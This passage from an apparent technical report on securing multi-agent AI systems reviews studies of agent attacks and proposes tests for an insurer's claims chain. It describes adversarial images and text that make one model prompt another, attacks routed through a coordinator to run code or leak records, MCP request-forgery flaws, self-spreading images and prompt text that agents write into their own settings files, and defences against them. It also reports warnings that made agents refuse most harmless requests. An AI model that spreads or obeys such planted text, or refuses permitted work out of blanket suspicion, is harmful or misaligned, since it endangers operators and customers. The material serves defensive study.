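The payment agent's 94% is based on only 18 orders, because the coordinator stopped the rest. The tester should therefore also send a few hundred forged orders directly to the payment agent. Otherwise, if the coordinator is strong and the payment agent is weak, the insurer won't see the weakness until it replaces the coordinator.

### A model that writes prompts for other models

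An attacker can also try to make one model write the attack on the next. *The Wolf Within* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this early on with two open models now mainly of historical interest, LLaVA for images and PandaGPT for sound. The paper calls the manipulated model the wolf and the model that receives its output the sheep. A user asks the wolf for something harmless, such as a description of a picture. The wolf's answer becomes the prompt for the sheep, which produces the forbidden content.

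Tan and colleagues started with an ordinary picture and added faint noise. The wolf processed the noisy picture and generated text, and the sheep received that text with the same picture. As with other adversarial images, software then adjusted the noise step by step to bring the sheep's answer closer to the harmful one they wanted. This calculation runs backwards through both models, so the attacker needs the complete weights of both. Tan and colleagues assume this access on the grounds that some models are openly available and others might leak.

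The researchers tested 14 kinds of forbidden content, including malware, fraud and privacy violations, and judged the answers by hand. With LLaVA, the attack worked in 93% of trials on average, ranging from 82% to 100% depending on the kind of content. With PandaGPT, it averaged 31% and ranged from 0% to 76%. The samples were small. The paper lists 18 trials for each kind of content, but all the percentages correspond to 17.

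The sheep also received the noisy picture, so these rates don't show how much the wolf's text influenced it. The picture alone may account for much of the effect, and the experiment never gave the sheep the wolf's text with a clean picture. The insurer's tester can separate the two effects by sending the coordinator the photo model's report without the photo, then the photo with a clean report, and finally both. If the attack needs both, leaving photos out of messages whose receivers don't need them may be enough to stop it.

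The wolf's prompts were also unintelligible to people. An employee reading the messages between the agents would probably have noticed that something was wrong but not known what it was. Tan and colleagues report that some of their pictures and prompts also worked on models other than the ones used to make them, but they give examples rather than a success rate.

### Attacks that go through the coordinator

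Later studies assume that the attacker has much less access. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked open-source frameworks in which a coordinator assigns work to specialised agents, such as one that reads web pages and one that runs programs. The attacker controls only a web page or file that the system will read, and writes its text to look like a technical message, such as an error whose fix is to run a certain program. The reading agent reports the error accurately. To finish the task, the coordinator then passes the fix to the agent that can run programs.

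With GPT-4o, attacks through web pages made the system run the attacker's program in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the coordinator's design. Some other combinations of model and coordinator ran it every time. The attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted ordinary prompt injection and refused harmful requests, so a company that tested only those agents could have judged the system safe. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the rates are weak evidence about today's products. But the mechanism requires only that a coordinator treats a report as a description of the situation and tries to solve the problem described.

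*OMNI-Leak* (2026), by Naik, Culligan and colleagues, demonstrates an attack that steals data through the coordinator. One agent queries a company's database and another sends messages. Access controls keep the attacker from seeing the private records, but the attacker can put text into a part of the database that the agents read. When an employee with the necessary permission asks an ordinary question, the database agent reads the planted text, retrieves private records, and passes them to the coordinator with a request to send them on. The messaging agent then sends them to the attacker.

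The access controls work correctly throughout, because the employee was allowed to see the data and the controls don't check where the question originated. Naik and colleagues found models vulnerable with and without step-by-step reasoning, even when the attacker didn't know the details of the system's design. This attack also used only text. At the insurer, the repair shop is in a similar position, since it writes estimates that the coordinator later reads with the insurer's permissions. A tester could invent an address for another customer, put a request for it in an estimate, and check whether the address appears in the payment reason.

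### A coordinator and six specialists under attack

The most detailed experiment with a multimodal chain is HAM3, from May 2026. For *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a coordinator answers questions about pictures with the help of six specialist agents. The specialists handle general image understanding, people's attributes, object detection, image conversion, image segmentation (dividing a picture into regions) and programming. They have 13 tools between them, and the agents keep both shared and individual memories. The researchers tested the system on 5,984 picture-question pairs from GQA, a dataset whose questions take several steps to answer.

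Zhou and colleagues ran the system with five models and three working methods. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and acting, Plan-and-Solve agents write a complete plan and then carry it out, and Reflexion agents review their own attempts and use the criticism to improve. Without an attack, the system answered 59% to 61% of the questions correctly, depending on the method.

The attack success rate counts only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, so a success effectively means that the system got a picture wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The agents could not pay anyone or leak anything, so these figures measure how easily an attacker can corrupt a chain's conclusions, not how often agents take harmful actions.

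The attacks work at three levels. Perception attacks change the picture, the text or both. Communication attacks change the messages, the shared memory or the connections between agents. Reasoning attacks interfere with how an agent works towards its answer, and Zhou and colleagues also count fake tools and altered roles among them. The table below gives the results under ReAct for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and for GPT-4o. The last column applies the attacks to the insurer's chain.

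| Level | What the attack changes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4o | Who could do this at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The picture | 57.7% | 41.8% | A customer |
| Perception | The text | 55.2% | 38.2% | A customer |
| Perception | Picture and text together | 60.8% | 43.2% | A customer |
| Communication | Adds or replaces an agent | 60.7% | 41.8% | Someone able to register agents |
| Communication | Makes agents wait for each other in a circle | 65.0% | 49.0% | Someone able to write into the agents' prompts |
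| Communication | Puts false notes in several agents' memories | 55.2% | 42.5% | Someone with write access; perhaps a customer whose words the coordinator saves |
| Communication | Adds the same false instruction to several agents' standing instructions | 62.2% | 44.7% | Someone with a developer's access |
| Reasoning | Adds or substitutes fake tools | 76.7% | 64.2% | Someone who controls a tool server |
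| Reasoning | Rewrites an agent's role | 65.5% | 39.7% | Someone with a developer's access |
| Reasoning | Inserts or replaces reasoning steps | 78.3% | 65.0% | Someone able to alter the agents' working text |

The study's best-known figure is the 78.3% for corrupted reasoning steps, but a customer could not carry out that attack as Zhou and colleagues tested it. They put misleading text directly into the notes that an agent writes while working out its answer. An outsider would first have to break into the software or find an input that makes the agent write the misleading step itself. The fake tools are a more realistic concern for companies that connect to other people's MCP servers. The joint attack on picture and text is the closest to what the insurer's customers could do, and its figures were 60.8% for the small model and 43.2% for GPT-4o.

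Comparing the levels is therefore a poor guide to which deserves the most attention. Attacks on reasoning succeed more often partly because the attacker starts with a much greater advantage. The difference is also smaller when measured by correct answers. Under ReAct, attacks on perception cut the share of correct answers from 59% to 29%, and attacks on reasoning cut it to 24%.

Zhou and colleagues report that blocked communication, the attack that makes agents wait for each other, reached 65.0% with ReAct and 71.8% with Plan-and-Solve, both on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They write that the higher figure is about 28 points above shared false instructions and 15 above false memories, but the gaps in their results table are about 16 and 9. Attacks on reasoning worked best in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, not in all of them as the paper concludes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Plan-and-Solve,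 the best attack on reasoning reached 69.5%, which is lower than the 71.8% for blocked communication.

With the small model, fewer of these attacks succeeded when the chain of agents reviewed its own work. Corrupted reasoning steps succeeded in 61.7% of cases under Reflexion, which includes self-review, compared with 78.3% under ReAct. With GPT-4o, however, they succeeded in 52.2% of cases under Reflexion and 48.7% under Plan-and-Solve, which has no comparable review step. An insurer that adds self-review should test it with its own model before relying on it for protection. Developers have since replaced all five models in the study.

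For anyone who relies on agents to check each other, the most worrying result is how often the agents made the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues separated failures confined to one agent from those in which several agents gave the same or matching wrong answers. These shared errors made up 58.8% of failures after attacks on perception, 49.8% after attacks on communication and 58.4% after attacks on reasoning. Their summary says that more than half of successful attacks misled several agents alike, which is true for perception and reasoning but not quite for communication.

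These shared errors don't prove that one agent persuaded another. Within each test, the agents ran on the same model, and an altered picture could reach several of them directly, so they could all misread it in the same way without exchanging messages. Either way, if the insurer's payment agent opens the same photo with the same model and agrees with the damage report, its agreement is very weak evidence that the report is right. A tester can tell the two explanations apart by blocking the messages between the agents and repeating the attack. If the agents still agree on the wrong answer, the cause is the shared input or the shared model.

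Checking whether a photo fits its description would not have helped much either, because the manipulated pairs matched better on average than the originals. Zhou and colleagues measured this with CLIP, a model that scores how well pictures and texts match. The original pairs averaged 15.8%, and pairs under the joint attack averaged 20.4%. The original questions often concerned a small detail of the picture, while the attack had altered the picture and text to support each other.

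### The flaws disclosed in deployed tool servers

Ordinary software can also trust its caller too much. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported in October 2026 that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. They were Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM, and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

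The flaw is called server-side request forgery. An agent gives the tool server all or part of a web address, and the server fetches it without checking where it leads. Whoever influences the agent can therefore choose what the server contacts. The server usually sits inside the company's network, so it can reach internal systems that an outsider cannot. At the insurer, a repair shop's estimate might contain a link, supposedly to more photos, that leads to an internal system. The tool server could then fetch confidential records and put them into the coordinator's context.

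Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. According to *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the program cleaned up its input, but a manipulated path could make the contacted server answer with a redirect, which the program followed without checking the new destination. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. The rating reflects that an attacker needs no account and no action by a user, that the flaw can expose or alter data but doesn't interrupt the service, and that nobody had reported an attack. The entry dates from July 30, so the flaw was public more than two months before Mohiuddin's update.

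Google's fix restricts which ranges of internet addresses the program may contact. It also protects against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name leads to a harmless address when the software checks it and to an internal one when the software connects.

JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetch content. One accepted only approved domains, but the other fetched any address it received. Mohiuddin rated this flaw medium, and Stanciuc reports that JPMorgan confirmed and fixed it. Weaviate now limits the affected settings to Google's own servers. The security company Rapid7 fixed a much less serious flaw, rated 2.7, in September. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings in early October.

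Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all introduce it. The fixes fit that prediction. JPmorgan's case is especially good evidence. The bank had adapted its server from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address, so the bank's developers must have introduced the flaw themselves. Still, a list of flawed servers doesn't show how common the flaw is without a count of the servers that don't have it.

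Mohiuddin also considers these flaws part of a wider pattern that he named protocol pivoting. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, presents it as a new class of attack in which an attacker gets in through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains abilities that only another protocol offers. In one of its scenarios, an attacker enters through an MCP tool and then uses A2A to obtain the privileges of a more powerful agent. In another, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A and uses that position to add capabilities through MCP. According to the preprint, these attacks are possible because the protocols were designed separately, and each was secured as if it operated alone.

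Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec disagrees that this is new and regards it as essentially a form of prompt injection, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to each other through MCP").

Vervier has the better case on the individual steps. The attacker gets in by prompt injection, and server-side request forgery is much older than language models. The term "confused deputy", for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone with less, dates from 1988. The fixed flaws don't settle the matter in Mohiuddin's favour. Google's, for example, requires only one caller and one insecure tool server, and neither the flaw nor its fix depends on a message passing from MCP to A2A. The preprint's useful observation is that a team can review each protocol separately,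 find both acceptable, and never test a message that passes through both.

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a related draft from June apparently by the same researcher, states that the MCP specification does not define binding security requirements. This is overstated, because the specification does require software to distrust the labels on tools from untrusted servers. The draft was a proposal for discussion, not an internet standard.

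The insurer needs to test both the tool servers and the passage between protocols. To test the tool servers, the tester sets up a dummy internal page containing a code word and puts links to it in an invented estimate, some direct and some through a redirect. The code word should never appear in the coordinator's context, whichever of the server's tools the coordinator uses. At JPMorgan, one tool was safe and the one next to it was not. To test the passage between protocols, the tester adds a request for a one-euro payment to the estimate. The request enters through the claims database over MCP and can reach the payment agent only over A2A. If the payment arrives in the test account, the logs from both protocols should show which agent turned the repair shop's request into an instruction.

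## Working out how fast an attack spreads among agents, and stopping it

If a hidden instruction in a customer's photo reaches the insurer's payment agent, the insurer makes one false payment. The damage can be far greater if the agents that receive the instruction also keep it and pass it on to other agents, because each of them becomes a new source. An attack that makes agents do this is called an infectious jailbreak. Whether it dies out or spreads widely depends mostly on how often an affected agent passes it on and how soon that agent gets rid of it.

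### An image that agents hand to each other

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, introduced the idea with simulated agents that chat in pairs about pictures. Each agent has a multimodal model, a record of its last three chats and an album of ten pictures. In each round, software randomly pairs up the agents and makes one in each pair the asker and the other the answerer. The asker writes a short plan for the chat, and a search program picks the picture in the asker's album that best matches the plan. The asker sends that picture with a question. The answerer replies and adds the picture to its own album, replacing the oldest one if the album is full.

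A single adversarial image can exploit all of these steps. The image matches almost any plan, so the search program nearly always picks it. It makes both the asker and the answerer write the same harmful sentence. The answerer also stores the image and, when it next becomes an asker, sends the image to another agent. The attacker only has to get the image into one album.

Gu and colleagues adjusted the image's pixels to produce all three effects at once: the search result, the harmful question and the harmful answer. This required full access to the model and the search program. They used 512 chats from a system of 64 agents to make the image, then tested it on new agents with different personalities and albums.

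### The spread equation

Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. Let β be the chance that a carrier, when it is the asker, passes the image to a partner that does not have it yet. Let γ be the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for example because newer pictures push it out of the album.

A system of N agents has N/2 chats per round. In each chat, the asker carries the image with probability c, the answerer lacks it with probability 1 − c, and the image gets across with probability β. A chat therefore adds βc(1 − c) carriers on average. Multiplying by N/2 chats and dividing by N agents gives an increase of βc(1 − c)/2 in the share of carriers. In the same round, a share γc of all agents recovers. Together:

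dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

At first, almost no agent has the image, so 1 − c is close to 1 and the right-hand side is roughly (β/2 − γ)c. If β is greater than 2γ, the number of carriers then grows exponentially. Growth slows as carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and stops when gains equal losses, which happens when β(1 − c)/2 = γ, or c = 1 − 2γ/β. If β is at most 2γ, losses exceed gains at every level above zero, and the attack dies out.

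The number of agents that start with the image affects how long this takes but not the final level. The table shows four cases.

| β | γ | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The image reaches everyone; from one carrier among a million agents, it reaches half of them in about 28 rounds |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Two thirds of the agents stay infected |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | The attack dies out, but going from two thirds to 1% takes about 330 rounds |
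| 0.6 | 0.4 | The attack dies out, and going from two thirds to 1% takes about 31 rounds |

The third case lies exactly on the threshold. A defence that only just reaches the threshold ends the attack in theory, but many agents stay infected for a long time, so the insurer should aim well past it.

In the first case, the image reaches half of the N agents in about 2 ln N rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 28 rounds for a million agents and only 14 more for a billion. These figures slightly overstate the speed because they treat time as continuous, whereas an agent that receives the image can't pass it on until the next round. A round-by-round calculation gives about 34 rounds for a million agents and 17 more for a billion. Either way, operators of a system a thousand times larger have little extra time to react.

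### What happened in the simulations

Gu and colleagues ran most of their tests with 256 agents based on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023. They counted an agent as infected only if it wrote the attacker's sentence word for word. When the researchers changed each colour value in the picture by at most 8/255, 89% of the agents had written the sentence at least once by round 16, and 98% wrote it in round 24. The attack also worked when they changed only a border six pixels wide.

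Smaller albums slowed the spread, as the equation predicts, because agents lost the image sooner. In round 16, 44% of agents wrote the harmful sentence when albums held two pictures, compared with 85% when they held ten. With two-picture albums, the share still passed 90% by about round 24.

Gu and colleagues also had the system randomly resize, flip and compress the pictures. They prepared the image for these changes and allowed larger alterations to it. The share of infected agents still rose to around 90%, then fluctuated. The attack also worked on a second open model, InstructBLIP. In a system where half the agents used each model, an image made for both models infected almost all the agents.

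In another test, the harmful sentence was a tool call, and almost every agent wrote it before round 24. The tool was a harmless placeholder, but at the insurer such a call could be a payment order.

In the best-known result, 96% of about a million agents were writing the harmful sentence in round 22. According to the paper's text, Gu and colleagues began by putting the image into 1,024 albums to save computing time, although a figure caption describes a single infected agent at the start. The text must be right, because with perfect transmission and no recovery, the round-by-round calculation also gives 96% in round 22 for 1,024 starting albums, but less than 1% for a single one. The match between the calculation and the reported result is good evidence for the equation under these conditions. One infected agent could still have reached nearly all the others, but it would have needed about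 17 more rounds.

Some attacks with smaller alterations failed because many agents carrying the image no longer wrote the exact sentence, even though the image kept spreading from album to album. Some of these agents wrote a slightly different harmful sentence or added irrelevant text. An insurer that counts only harmful outputs would therefore underestimate how many agents carry the image, and a change in the conversation could later trigger the harmful output.

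Gu and colleagues also tried two other attacks, a picture with written instructions and a planted chat message, but neither infected any agents. This is only weakly reassuring today, because newer models are much better at reading text in pictures, and the screen-reading agents in *VPI-Bench* followed visible instructions.

The agents also did nothing but chat, and they met at random. Real systems usually have fixed connections. A coordinator that exchanges messages with every other agent can spread an attack to all of them in one round, which an equation based on random pairs doesn't capture.

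### Applying the equation to the insurer

The insurer's chain runs in one direction, from the customer to the bank, so an image normally passes through it only once. The image can spread only if there is a way back to the start, which the shared memory may provide. For example, if the coordinator looks up photos of similar damage in old claim files to estimate a repair cost, and saves copies of them in the new file, a harmful photo could move from file to file. The same reasoning would then apply to files instead of agents.

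The attack grows only if each carrier produces, on average, more than one new carrier before it disappears. In the equation, a carrier produces β/2 new carriers per round and lasts an average of 1/γ rounds, for a total of β/(2γ). If a claim file with the harmful photo leads to 0.6 new copies a month and stays searchable for two years, it produces about 14 copies. If the insurer removes old photos from the search after one month, the file produces 0.6 copies and the attack dies out.

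The insurer can estimate both parts in a test copy of the chain. The tester puts a harmless photo with a code word into one file, counts how many new files contain the code word after a month, and records when each copy stops appearing in search results. An ordinary photo gives too low an estimate because an attacker would design the image to match as many searches as possible, so the tester should repeat the count with the search program set to return the test photo every time.

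Having the coordinator save a reference to the old photo instead of a copy would help more than shortening the storage time. There would then be only one copy, and deleting it would remove the photo from every claim. The insurer can also set an alarm for any photo that turns up in far more searches than the others.

### A cure that spreads like the attack

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a defence for systems in which the defender controls only a few of the agents. The defender's agents check their own answers with a language model. When an answer looks harmful, they use the picture that caused it to produce a "cure", an image that ranks higher than the harmful one in the search but leads to ordinary answers. Other agents then retrieve the cure instead and pass it on through their normal chats.

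The defender can make the cure from the harmful image, preserving much of what the original picture showed, or from a harmless picture. Either cure works if it converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones. The check doesn't need to be very accurate, because the defender's agents usually see a spreading image several times. In tests, the check classified 89% of answers correctly when it had three tries at each.

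Wu and colleagues used the same kind of simulation as Gu and colleagues, with 128 agents, four of which belonged to the defender. By round 50, the cure had reduced the share of agents behaving harmfully to 0% to 3%, compared with 94% to 99% without it. But the share had peaked at 55% to 78% before falling, and 84% to 92% of the agents had behaved harmfully at least once by round 32.

Late recovery may be acceptable when a chatbot writes something offensive, but it is much less useful for the insurer, because the payment agent can lose the money with a single harmful action. Using 16 defending agents instead of four lowered the peak to about 40%, so earlier detection helps but doesn't prevent the initial spread.

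Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence, obtains the cure and tries to outrank it. The second wave was much smaller than the first. They argue that the defender has the easier task because a cure only has to rank high, while a harmful image must also trigger the harmful answer. That is a good argument that the cure is easier to make, but the defender starts only after a harmful image has arrived, so each new attack has time to spread before its cure exists.

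### Finding the image and deleting it

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, May 2026) presented a defence that removes the harmful image instead of competing with it. Before an agent talks to others, it rehearses a few conversations with itself, playing people with different names and personalities. In a healthy agent, these people lead to different images and answers, while in an infected one the same image keeps coming up and the answers become alike.

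The method measures how varied the pictures are by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of rehearsals that retrieved a given picture. The entropy is zero if every rehearsal retrieved the same picture. A second measure compares the meaning of the conversations. The method treats an agent as infected only if both values fall below limits taken from healthy systems.

The agent then has to find the image. If the meaning of the rehearsed conversations has changed abruptly since the last check, the infection is probably recent, and the agent deletes its newest picture and chat record. Otherwise, it splits the album in half and checks each half. It keeps splitting any suspicious part until that part has three or fewer pictures, then deletes them.

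Ma and colleagues tested the method on 128 agents, four of them infected at the start. Without a defence, the share of agents infected at least once rose above 95%. With the method, it was at most 5.47%, or seven agents, and in most settings it was zero. With Cowpox, nearly all agents usually became infected at some point in the same tests.

This comparison favours the newer method, because it ran on every agent and could remove the image before the first chat. Cowpox needs to run on only a few agents, but it can't act until the image reaches one of them. An insurer that controls its whole chain can use the newer method, but a company whose agents talk to many other companies' agents may be able to protect only its own.

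In one test, the method removed 97.7% of the harmful images but also 19.4% of the harmless ones. At the insurer, those harmless images could include evidence for a claim, so moving suspicious photos to a separate store would be better than deleting them.

In another test, with 800 agents, the method found 88% to 100% of the infected ones and wrongly flagged 6% to 7% of the healthy ones. Ma and colleagues state that 70% of these agents were infected, but their accuracy figures are consistent only with 30%. The infection rate matters because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when infections are rarer. Among 1,000 agents with ten infected, the method would raise 56 to 70 false alarms and about ten real ones.

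The check takes twice as long with the recommended four personalities as with one, and four times as long with eight. With only one or two, it missed most infected agents.

Ma and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the method. They argue that such an attacker faces a conflict, because an image must produce repetitive behaviour to spread reliably, and that repetition makes it detectable. The spread equation suggests a way around this, because β only has to exceed 2γ. An image that the search program picks only some of the time can therefore still take over if agents rarely lose it. Such an image would leave more variety in the rehearsals and might escape detection.

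The evidence from other models is also a little weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues report results for four models, but the figures for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP match to two decimal places, both for the undefended attack and for Cowpox. Two different models would almost certainly not produce identical results, so one set is probably a copying error. All three studies of infectious images used small open models, the newest from 2024, so they don't show how such an image would spread among the leading models of late 2026.

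### Does a cure make all agents alike?

Ma and colleagues object that a cure works only by becoming the picture that every agent retrieves. The agents stop writing harmful sentences but don't return to normal, because they all now talk about the cure. In the theory behind this objection, the variety of retrieved pictures shrinks towards zero as the cure takes over.

The measurements partly support this. Over 64 rounds with LLaVA-1.5, the attack alone reduced the variety of retrieved pictures to 27–29% of its normal level. Variety was 41–60% of normal with Cowpox and 100% with the foresight method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents tend to choose only one or two cures, which can make conversations monotonous.

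With Cowpox, however, the agents' texts still differed from each other about as much as in a healthy system, although their topics had moved further from the usual ones than with the foresight method. It is therefore too strong to say that all agents answered alike in these tests. The foresight method didn't always preserve variety either. With InternVL2, the variety of pictures fell to 54% of normal by round 64 under the foresight method, compared with 18% under Cowpox.

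How much this matters depends on what the agents use the pictures for. If the insurer's coordinator compares each claim with photos of similar damage, a cure that always comes up first would replace the relevant photos with an irrelevant one. The repair estimates would get worse, but a filter for harmful content would not detect the problem because no agent would be doing anything forbidden.

### Text that copies itself

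Text can spread from agent to agent if it includes a request to pass it on. This attack is often called prompt infection. An early example, Morris II, spread through AI email assistants in a simplified test environment. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried a much more persistent version on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations. They ran the unmodified program on an isolated network and tested only text.

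OpenClaw reads certain settings files whenever it starts and treats them as instructions from its owner. In a lasting form of boundary laundering, the attack gets an agent to copy the hostile text into one of these files. From then on, the agent carries out the attacker's task every time it starts and recommends the text to other agents it encounters.

Zhang and colleagues delivered the text through a web page, an add-on from a public marketplace, or a direct message. They ran 2,250 trials with five models and counted a trial as a success only if the text stayed in the settings, the attacker's task ran, and the agent passed the text on. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. These models were in wide use in early 2026, so the results are much better evidence about recent systems than the image studies are. However, the tests did not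 include the leading closed models, and newer versions have since replaced several of the models tested.

Attacks through add-ons succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate, which for DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 54% after one attempt to 78% after up to three.

Once the text was in the settings file, no agent removed it. In all 90 trials that checked this, it was still there after five restarts. In the spread equation, γ was zero unless a person or another program intervened.

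Direct messages weakened as they spread because each agent had to rewrite the text. After a few hops, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague. In tests of up to five hops, chains of direct messages averaged 3.0 hops, compared with 4.1 for web pages and 4.8 for add-ons, where each agent received the same unchanged file. The insurer should therefore pay particular attention to hops that carry exact copies, such as files and links.

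Zhang and colleagues then estimated how far the attack could spread among 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. If owners clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, 95% to 97% of all agents end up infected, depending on the model. If they clean half, 37% to 58% still end up infected. If each agent contacts only one other per cycle and owners clean half of the infected agents, the attack dies out.

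These projections are closer to a worst case than a forecast. They assume that every agent has default settings and that each contact succeeds as often as in the laboratory, where the attacker had up to three attempts of eight messages each. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real channels are busier, that people may notice strange requests, and that the attack would spread more slowly. The result for a single contact is still useful to the insurer, because the insurer can reduce how many others each agent can message much more easily than it can make a model immune.

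### Why warnings failed and a sandbox worked

Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of written warnings on four of the models. Without a warning, the attack succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and a rule to treat messages and web pages as data rather than instructions reduced it to 53%. Even an explicit ban on changing the settings files in response to outside requests left it at 37%. In many of the failures, the warning and the hostile text were in the same file, and the model followed the hostile text because its steps were more concrete.

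Restricting which commands the agents could run stopped the attacker's task in every trial, so the success rate was zero by the study's definition. But the attack still spread. The hostile text entered the settings in 75% of trials, and agents passed it on in 70%, because neither step needed the blocked commands. These agents carried the attack without showing its harmful effects, like the albums that kept the image without producing the harmful sentence. Similarly, a block on unauthorised payments at the insurer could stop money from leaving but not remove the instruction from the claim file, where a later agent with fewer restrictions could act on it.

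Running the agent's tools in a sandbox reduced all three steps to zero. The agent could change only temporary copies of its files, which disappeared when the session ended, so the hostile text never reached the real settings. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But the agent can't keep useful changes to those files either, so a person or a separate program has to make them.

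Few owners seem to use this protection. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, none turned on the sandbox and three restricted commands. Fifty-one required a login, but that doesn't stop an authorised contact from passing on a hostile message. Published files may not be typical of all installations, but they include the templates that new users copy.

The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a program developed separately from OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues' adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials with Minimax-M2.5, while the comparable attack on OpenClaw succeeded in 91%. Hermes scans add-ons for suspicious commands and opens their full text only when needed, and both measures made the attack harder. But the scanner never flagged the request to pass the text on, which was in ordinary language.

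### When safer agents cooperate less

A defence can also stop an attack by making agents refuse too much. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using seven text-only agents in a simulated chemistry laboratory. One agent managed the project, another controlled the laboratory robot, and the others had jobs such as reading the literature or analysing data. After the agents had started working, an attacker sent one of them a message meant to cause an explosion. This agent was neither the manager nor the robot's controller, so the attack had to spread to other agents to succeed.

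Peigné and colleagues compared two kinds of defence. The first was a written instruction to watch for attacks. The second, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of the agent refusing a different hostile message. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active one, in which it also warns the others. They measured cooperation by counting how many harmless but unusual requests the agents accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, which newer models have since replaced.

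| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Unusual harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the laboratory safer but its agents much less helpful. With the active instruction, one version of GPT-4o prevented every explosion but accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. A test that measured only security would have missed this drop.

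The vaccines improved safety without a measurable loss of cooperation, so the trade-off is not inevitable. A likely reason is that an example shows the agent what an attack looks like, while a general warning makes anything unusual seem suspicious. The active vaccine's lead over the instructions was only two or three percentage points, which is too small to treat as a real difference when each figure has a margin of error of about two points. The vaccines were also unreliable on individual models. The passive one made no difference to GPT-4o mini, which caused an explosion in half of the simulations with or without it.

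Peigné and colleagues ran only 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence, based on 12 fairly simple hostile messages, and did not test attackers who knew about the vaccine. Accepting odd requests is also a rough measure of cooperation, since a team can refuse some of them and still work well.

The insurer can make the same comparison with honest claims that look unusual, such as those from customers who have just changed banks or whose photos show a handwritten note from the garage. If 50 of 1,000 daily claims are like this and a warning lowers acceptance as much as the passive instruction did, the coordinator would wrongly hold up about 17 more claims a day. The insurer should remove old photos from the search or protect the settings files before it adds warnings, because those steps don't make the coordinator more suspicious of customers.

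## Measuring how an honest mistake grows along a chain

The insurer can lose money even without an attacker. Suppose a customer photographs a scratched door with the shadow of a branch across it, and the photo model reports a dent. The coordinator looks up the price of repairing a dent, and the payment agent transfers several hundred euros too much. Only the photo model made a mistake in reading the photo, but the coordinator also had the photo and didn't check the report against it.

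Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, call this snowballing. They trace it to one agent misdescribing an image and later agents taking the description as fact instead of looking again. A better photo model would misdescribe fewer photos, but the coordinator would be no more likely to notice the remaining errors.

The second mechanism doesn't require images. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes text-only agents whose small inaccuracies turn into a false consensus over several rounds. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents are more likely to accept a claim when it is repeated, and they store and reuse unverified claims.

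### Less attention to the picture at every turn

Yu and colleagues had agents take turns improving an answer about a picture. Each agent received the picture and text from earlier agents. The researchers measured attention, a set of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much the network draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one.

The main analysis used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, on POPE, a test made up of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On the first turn, the image tokens, which represent small patches of the picture, received 0.165 of the attention on average. Their share fell to 0.099 by the tenth turn and 0.063 by the twentieth, a drop of 62%. Attention to the instructions, which include the earlier agents' text, rose. Five other models showed the same pattern.

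The agents' answers also began to get worse at about five turns, and after 20 turns they were worse than a single agent's. The insurer's chain has fewer hops than that and works differently. The agents in the study had equal status and kept revising one answer, while the insurer's coordinator makes a decision and passes it on.

Attention and accuracy fell together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. Each turn added text, and because attention weights must add up to 1, more text tends to leave less attention for the picture even if the text is harmless.

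*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an object's position in the text can mislead methods that use a model's internal signals to find invented objects in its image descriptions. Removing the sentences before an object lowered its scores from two attention-based methods, and the object's new position explained 93% and 98% of the change. Treating later words as more suspicious, with no other signal, ranked an invented object above a real one about 80% of the time when averaged over six models, compared with 81% for the best method and 50% for guessing.

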